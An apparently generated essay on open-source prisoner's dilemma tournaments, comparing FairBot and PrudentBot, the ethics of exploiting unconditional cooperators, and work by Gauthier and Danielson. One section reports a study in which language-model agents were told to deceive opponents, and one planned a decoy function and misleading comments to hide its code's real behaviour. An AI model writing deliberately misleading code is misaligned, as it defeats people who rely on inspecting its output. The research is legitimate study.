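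The winner also gained points from four programs designed to cooperate only with opponents that had particular identification numbers. Multicore said this was not arranged and calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without those points. These programs resemble the servants that cooperate only with one favoured program. One of their authors explained that helping an existing program and then betting on it seemed more profitable than submitting a good program.

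### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. They first tested whether 12 models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. A punishing program applies a similar test to its opponents.

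OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 87.6% on the original code, 88.0% after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% after they replaced almost every name with a meaningless one. Models were less accurate on programs that used randomness, which is consistent with the difficulties in the 2013 tournament. Newer models might do better.

Errors of this size could matter to PrudentBot. Suppose a model performed its DefectBot test and wrongly rejected 12% of conditional cooperators. With the standard payoffs, PrudentBot would still beat FairBot in population B, where the limit is 20%. But it would lose to FairBot in a population with 5% CooperateBots and 65% conditional cooperators, where the limit is 4%. The actual error rate could be quite different, since predicting a response to DefectBot is a different task.

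In the main experiment, two agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other for ten rounds. Each agent first described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python code. After each match, the agents saw the results and each other's latest code and wrote new programs, until each had written ten. The researchers repeated this process ten times for each pairing. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

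The agents had one of three instructions:

- Payoff maximisers tried to get the highest score.
- Cooperative agents tried to get a high score while cooperating where possible, but defended themselves against exploitation.
- Deceptive agents tried to get a high score and could mislead opponents through the code they published.

All three types scored best against cooperative agents. The payoff maximisers and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to a degree that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as moderate. None of the three instructions asked for unconditional cooperation, so the experiment does not measure the gain from exploiting a CooperateBot.

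The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less later. They also became simpler, as the agents found that variants of tit-for-tat worked well. A program in a repeated game has less need to predict its opponent than one in a one-shot game, because it can respond to the opponent's earlier moves.

The researchers then used the average payoffs between the three types from 50-round games in a replicator model. All-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so which type takes over depends on the starting shares. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the replicator model, the shares of the three types change, but the agents do not write new programs in response.

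One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to predict its opponent's next move while making its code look like a simple rule. The plan included a decoy function and misleading comments, but the final program contained neither. Because such tricks are possible, a player may not be able to rely on what code appears to do. Misleading names or comments would not affect a sound proof about the code, but the study did not include formal proofs.

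In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperated with similar programs, without coordinating their code in advance. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 of 306 times. They were less brittle than CliqueBot, but the instructions explicitly encouraged both sides to look for similarity, and an opponent from a mixed population might have no such instruction.

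### Estimating the next population

The share of CooperateBots, c, is the share that matters most when choosing between FairBot and PrudentBot. CooperateBots made up 14% of the 2013 field and about 5% of the later one. Even if the entrants were a random sample of future opponents, the 95% confidence intervals for c would be 3% to 36% from the 2013 tournament and 1% to 16% from the later one. Against the original three types, PrudentBot would outscore FairBot by 0.14 points per match if c were 14%, and by 0.05 if it were 5%.

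The tournament results provide much less information about f, since the 2013 field had no known FairBot. A program that cooperates after a successful trial run might also cooperate with FairBot, but only if FairBot finished its proof search within that run's time limit. A player entering a similar contest would need to test this against the published programs.

The next field could also differ because people learn from the last one. After the 2013 results, several commenters said they would add a test for random programs and defect against them. Coin-flipping would then do worse under the same rules and payoffs. One commenter expected the second tournament's winner to be a program designed to beat the obvious improvements on the first.

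## Whether it is wise to exploit unconditional cooperators

PrudentBot does better than FairBot only because it defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues treat FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a flaw, but recognise that some readers will see it as a virtue not to exploit an opponent that trusts blindly. Their case for exploitation depends on premises that hold only in some situations.

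### The argument for exploitation

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. CooperateBot cooperates whatever the player's program does.
2. Nothing else that the player cares about depends on how the program treats CooperateBot.
3. Only the player's own score counts.
4. Defecting against CooperateBot pays 3 and cooperating pays 2, so the player should submit a program that defects.

The economist Ken Binmore argued in the 1980s, in work that Barasz and colleagues quote, that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents." He compared players who prepare only for opponents like themselves to a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. This principle supports PrudentBot's exploitation of unconditional cooperators, but Binmore's analysis also rejects cooperation in the prisoner's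 dilemma as irrational, which would rule out PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues add an example about the common cold. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus could either stay mild or mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the person cooperates by going out and spreading the virus, and the virus cooperates by staying mild. Cold viruses are very unlikely to mutate like this, so the virus is in effect a CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

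The cold virus example is deliberately silly, and a footnote to it weakens the comparison. Making people sicker usually gives a virus fewer chances to spread, so a real cold virus, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, would gain nothing by defecting. Still, many things, from viruses to governments, show signs of pursuing goals. Under a broad enough description, almost any of them could count as a CooperateBot in some prisoner's dilemma, so a rule of always repaying unconditional cooperation would create obligations to nearly everything.

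This is a good reason not to cooperate with an opponent just because it cooperates unconditionally. But unlike a virus, a CooperateBot in a tournament has a person behind it who chose to submit it and receives its payoff. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their two exceptions, for opponents that predict the player's behaviour and for opponents the player cares about, apply far more to people than to viruses.

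### Whether the opponent is really unconditional

A program can look like CooperateBot and still make its cooperation conditional. Suppose an apparent CooperateBot has probability h of defecting if the player's program does. Cooperating yields 2 either way, while defecting yields 3(1 - h) on average, so exploitation is better only if h is below (T - R)/(T - P), which is one third here. A proof that the opponent cooperates with everyone reduces h to zero. PrudentBot defects given such a proof, but it also defects when it merely fails to prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which does not reduce h to zero.

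Someone may submit a program that cooperates unconditionally because they expect others to cooperate. Some of the people who submitted CooperateBot in 2013 had predicted plenty of cooperation, and they might have submitted something else if they had expected more exploitation. A player might therefore see CooperateBot's cooperation as a response to other people's willingness to cooperate, and feel that they should repay it.

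The toxin puzzle, a thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, helps to show whether the author's prediction gives the player a reason to cooperate. Orr describes it in a review of *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*. A rich woman who is very good at judging intentions offers someone $1,000,000. She will pay at midnight if she believes the person intends to drink a toxin at 8 the next morning. The toxin would make them violently ill for a day. By morning the money has either arrived or not, so drinking the toxin brings only illness. Kavka and Michael Bratman think a person who reasons by expected payoff cannot form the intention to drink it. David Gauthier thinks they can, because he holds that it is rational to carry out an intention if it was rational to adopt it.

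Even Gauthier's view gives the player no reason to cooperate with CooperateBot in a single draw. In the puzzle, the intention to drink earns the money because the rich woman detects it. CooperateBot's programmer only forecasts how the field as a whole will play and never sees the player's program, so the player gains nothing by intending to cooperate with CooperateBot. Intending to cooperate with FairBot does earn its cooperation, because that intention is written into the player's code.

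Exploitation can, however, lower a player's average payoff if the author can predict what this particular player will submit. Suppose the author submits CooperateBot after predicting FairBot and DefectBot after predicting PrudentBot, and each prediction is right with probability q. Players who submit FairBot then average 2q, while players who submit PrudentBot average 3(1 - q), so the FairBot players do better if q is above 60%. But if the author would instead submit FairBot after predicting PrudentBot, the PrudentBot players average 3 - q, which is never less than the 2 that the FairBot players get.

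Decision theorists disagree about whether a high q gives the player a reason to choose FairBot. The same question arises in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already acted on a prediction of the player's choice. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by its effects. Since the opponent is already fixed, it recommends PrudentBot, which scores 1 more against CooperateBot and the same against DefectBot. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the opponent, so it recommends FairBot when q is above 60%. Barasz and colleagues make an exception for accurate prediction in their own example of a virus, writing that one might well negotiate with it if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

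Another argument for cooperating relies on similarity instead of prediction. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should make the choice that is better if both make it. This favours cooperation over defection but not CooperateBot over PrudentBot, because two players get 2 each whether both submit CooperateBot or both submit PrudentBot. A player about to submit PrudentBot against a known CooperateBot also has evidence that the two players did not reason alike.

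### A single draw and a lasting policy

The ability to exploit CooperateBot can lose a player points in other matches, even if the player meets CooperateBot only once and anonymously, because the same program plays every match. Let c, f and v be the shares of CooperateBots, conditional cooperators and punishing programs among the opponents, and let u be the fraction of conditional cooperators that PrudentBot fails to recognise. FairBot scores higher than PrudentBot whenever 2v + 2uf exceeds c. When CooperateBots make up 5% of opponents, a 2.5% share of punishing programs is enough to cancel PrudentBot's gain.

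A player who uses the same program repeatedly also has to consider how its victims will respond. Suppose the player meets one author in n matches, and the author submits CooperateBot until somebody exploits it, then switches permanently. FairBot earns 2 in every match, or 2n in total. PrudentBot earns 3 in the first match. After that it earns 2 per match if the author has switched to FairBot, but 0 if the author has switched to DefectBot or a punishing program. Let s be the probability of one of these hostile switches. PrudentBot's expected total is 3 + 2(1 - s)(n - 1), so FairBot earns more if

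s(n - 1)(R - P) > T - R.

With the standard payoffs, s has to exceed 1/(2(n - 1)).

| Matches with the same author | FairBot earns more if the chance of a hostile switch is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | never |
| 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 11 | 5% |
| 51 | 1% |

The player gains 1 point once and risks losing 2 points in every later match. If authors always switch to FairBot, PrudentBot stays 1 point ahead however many matches they play. If they never switch, PrudentBot gains another point each match. How exploitation affects future scores therefore depends mainly on what people submit after losing. The 2013 tournament provides little evidence about this, since its entrants never played a second round.

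Exploitation is more favourable under replicator dynamics, because program authors never act out of resentment. PrudentBot loses its advantage over FairBot as the CooperateBots disappear, but it never does worse than FairBot, so a player who expects the population to change this way should still exploit CooperateBots while any remain.

Kuipers, an artificial intelligence researcher, warns that a poorly formulated game theory model can make it seem best to exploit cooperative partners who have made themselves vulnerable. If many people follow such models, trust and cooperation decline throughout society, and it becomes harder to respond to threats such as climate change.

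In the open-source game, a loss of unconditional trust need not reduce cooperation, because FairBots can still verify each other's code. People cannot do this, so they have no equally reliable substitute for the lost trust. The warning therefore applies more strongly to human societies than to program tournaments. It also concerns harm to everyone, and a single exploiter bears only a small part of that harm, so someone who cares only about their own score could fully accept the warning and still exploit unconditional cooperators.

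### Counting the opponent's payoff

When PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, it gains 1 point over mutual cooperation, and CooperateBot's author loses 3. A player who cares about that loss might prefer to cooperate. Suppose the player values each point that the opponent gets at w times a point of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth R + wR and exploitation is worth T + wS, so cooperating with CooperateBot is better if

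w > (T - R)/(R - S).

With the standard payoffs, cooperating with an unconditional cooperator is worth 2 + 2w and exploiting it is worth 3 - w, where w is the weight the player gives the opponent's points relative to their own. Cooperating is better when w is above one third, so the player does not have to care about the opponent as much as about themselves. Exploiting gains the player 1 point and loses the opponent 3, so someone who would give up 1 point to save another person 3 should not exploit.

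Barasz and colleagues reply that such concern changes the payoffs. They write that the game with the virus would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma if people cared about viruses nearly as much as about their healthy friends. To test this, the next table shows the player's payoffs with w times the opponent's payoff added.

| Outcome for the player | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
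| Mutual cooperation | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Mutual defection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a defector | -1 | -0.4 | 0.5 |

At w = 0.5, cooperation gives the higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so the reply is correct. At w = 0.2, the player cares somewhat about the opponent, but the payoffs are still ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so exploitation is still the better choice. In *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, Tilley notes that several philosophers have shown that altruists can face prisoner's dilemmas too. He concludes that altruism alone does not reliably prevent these dilemmas, but he describes a particular form of it that would.

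The reply is right if the payoffs already include everything the player cares about. Concern for the opponent is then part of the 3, 2, 0 and -1, so adding w would count it twice, and only the player's own score counts, by definition. But the reply can't show that the numbers in a real situation are complete. If they are tournament points, money or days of illness, the player may care about other things too, and has to decide how much the opponent's loss matters before knowing whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

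A player who gives the opponent's points a weight w above one third should cooperate with DefectBot too, because the player loses 1 point by doing so and DefectBot's author gains 3. The table below shows each program's expected value in population B (c = 0.2, d = 0.3, f = 0.5), with the opponent's points weighted by w.

| w | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
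| 0.2 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| 1/3 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 2.80 | 2.40 |

PrudentBot is best when w is below one third, and CooperateBot is best when w is above it. FairBot is never the only best choice, because the player gives up 1 point by cooperating and the opponent gains 3, whether the opponent cooperates or defects. With other payoffs, the thresholds for cooperating with CooperateBot and with DefectBot can differ. If T were 2.5, cooperating with CooperateBot would be worthwhile when w exceeds about 0.17, but cooperating with DefectBot only when w exceeds 0.4. FairBot would be best between those values.

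With the standard payoffs, FairBot is the best choice only for a player who cares more about some opponents than others. There is some evidence that people do. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) summarises an argument by Levine that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in experiments on bargaining and public goods. Their preferences also seem to depend on how altruistic they think the other person is. Suppose a player in population B counts the points of CooperateBot's and FairBot's authors at half weight and ignores those of DefectBot's author. FairBot is then worth 2.1, PrudentBot 2.0 and CooperateBot 1.8. Somebody who objects to exploiting CooperateBot but doesn't want to reward DefectBot has preferences of this kind.

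### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Philosophers argued about exploiting unconditional cooperators before PrudentBot existed. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that self-interest can justify moral constraint. He compared his constrained maximizer, which behaves much like FairBot, with a straightforward maximizer, which takes the larger payoff in every match and therefore always defects.

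Gauthier did not assume that people can read each other perfectly. Elder (1993), in a hostile review of a later book by Peter Danielson, sets out his calculation. Let p be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability r, and a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit one with probability q. In all other cases both players defect. With the standard payoffs, the expected scores are:

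- Constrained maximizer: 2pr - (1 - p)q
- Straightforward maximizer: 3pq

If half the population are constrained maximizers, constraint is the better policy when r is more than twice q. If everyone can read everyone else perfectly, r is 1 and q is 0, and the scores become 2p and 0, the same as FairBot and DefectBot would get in a population made up of those two programs.

The calculation leaves out unconditional cooperators. It gives a self-interested person a reason to become a constrained maximizer instead of a straightforward one, but no reason to cooperate with people who would cooperate anyway. Danielson based his objection on this gap.

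### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) follows Gauthier in looking for a rational basis for moral constraint, but its reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does. Philipps's *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994) illustrates the difference with two merchants. Gauthier's merchant charges every customer a fair price, while Danielson's offers a fair price only to customers who bargain.

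A model by Nigel Howard, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports Danielson's claim that exploiting unconditional cooperators is the rational policy for a self-interested player. In the model, one player adopts one of four rules, and the other can choose its action based on that rule.

| First player's rule | Second player's payoff from cooperating | From defecting | Better response |
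|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| Always defect | -1 | 0 | Defect |
| Copy the other player | 2 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Do the opposite of the other player | -1 | 3 | Defect |

Together, the better responses make up reciprocal cooperation. A second player who adopts it does as well as possible against all four rules, just as PrudentBot does against CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot.

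The encyclopedia raises a difficulty for such policies. If players merely announce their intentions, nobody has reason to believe an intention that would be against the player's interest to carry out. Danielson avoids this problem by designing agents that must follow their programs. Only the cooperative part of the policy needs this commitment, however, because a player who meets an unconditional cooperator would still want to defect at the moment of acting. By contrast, a self-interested player would be tempted to abandon Gauthier's policy of cooperating with everyone who cooperates.

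### The "moral monster" and Danielson's reply

According to Philipps, Gauthier answered that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson made the charge the title of a chapter and responded on moral grounds, asking what kind of society each policy would produce. Constrained maximizers cooperate with each other and also support unconditional cooperators. But straightforward maximizers exploit unconditional cooperators, so constrained maximizers indirectly support the exploiters too. In a society of reciprocal cooperators, the unconditional cooperators disappear, along with the straightforward maximizers.

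Philipps illustrates the reply with Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will have nothing to eat. Applied to people, the same reasoning would justify eliminating the weak so that the wicked have no victims, or removing asylum seekers from a country so that neo-Nazis cannot attack them. Philipps argues that these cases make clear that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed, and that a state that considered itself bound by such reasoning would have given up being a moral entity.

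He finds a similar argument in Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury. Bentham thought that usurers benefited society, like pike among carp, because they shook people out of sluggishness and taught them to look after themselves. German liberals used this argument to get criminal penalties for usury abolished, and the criminal code of 1871 did not mention usury, though this soon changed. In the open-source game, the argument would imply that PrudentBot benefits people who submit CooperateBot by teaching them to submit FairBot.

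Philipps's objection is strongest when the victims, such as asylum seekers, cannot make themselves safe from attack. It is weaker here because an author who submits CooperateBot loses only points and can replace the program before the next tournament. Still, a gentler way to reduce the number of CooperateBots would be to publish a working FairBot and explain why it is safer, so that authors could switch without first losing 3 points to an exploiter.

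Danielson's claim about exploiters is also only partly right for this game. FairBots can drive out DefectBots without exploiting anyone, and PrudentBots also keep CooperateBots from later exceeding two thirds of the population. The moral case for exploitation is therefore reasonable when CooperateBots are close to that limit, but weak when they are rare. For example, exploiting the three CooperateBots among the 21 entries in 2013 would have done little to keep defectors out.

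Danielson later noted in *Competition among cooperators*, citing work by Sethi and Somanathan, that many kinds of reciprocity can survive evolutionary pressure. So the survival of reciprocal cooperators does not by itself show that a society needs them rather than a more lenient kind. Danielson's own preference also depended on the setting. In a note to his 1988 review of *Morals by Agreement*, he mentions that he had argued for a version of conditional cooperation over reciprocal cooperation in the repeated games studied by Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

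### Whether self-interest can settle the question

Elder's more basic objection applies to both Gauthier and Danielson. They ask when it is useful for an agent to constrain itself, which Elder considers a question about prudence, not ethics. He thinks virtues are part of a good life, not a means to some further benefit. He also doubts that a single number can represent everything that benefits a person, since the pleasure of cooperating and the pride of succeeding alone may not be comparable.

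If Elder is right, a merchant who charges the fair price only to customers who bargain isn't fair, however well the policy pays. But then Gauthier's merchant isn't fair either if he charges everyone the same price only because it is profitable. The objection is therefore a reason to judge the player's motives as well as the program, but it gives no reason to prefer FairBot to PrudentBot when the player chooses purely for the score.

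Danielson's defence, which Elder quotes, is that "one must start somewhere", and that his book starts by assuming that amoral rationality matters. He assumes selfish agents because they are the hardest case for cooperation, without claiming that people are selfish. If even selfish agents have reason to constrain themselves, other agents presumably do too.

Assuming that agents are selfish is a sensible way to argue for cooperation, but it does not work as an argument for exploitation. If selfish agents have reason to cooperate with FairBot, agents who also care about others have at least as much reason. But a selfish agent's reason to defect against CooperateBot is a gain of 1 point, and concern for the other player's loss of 3 can outweigh it. In later essays, Gauthier gives grounds for his own growing disenchantment with central elements of the maximizing theory he started from, according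 to a review of his *Rational Deliberation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.
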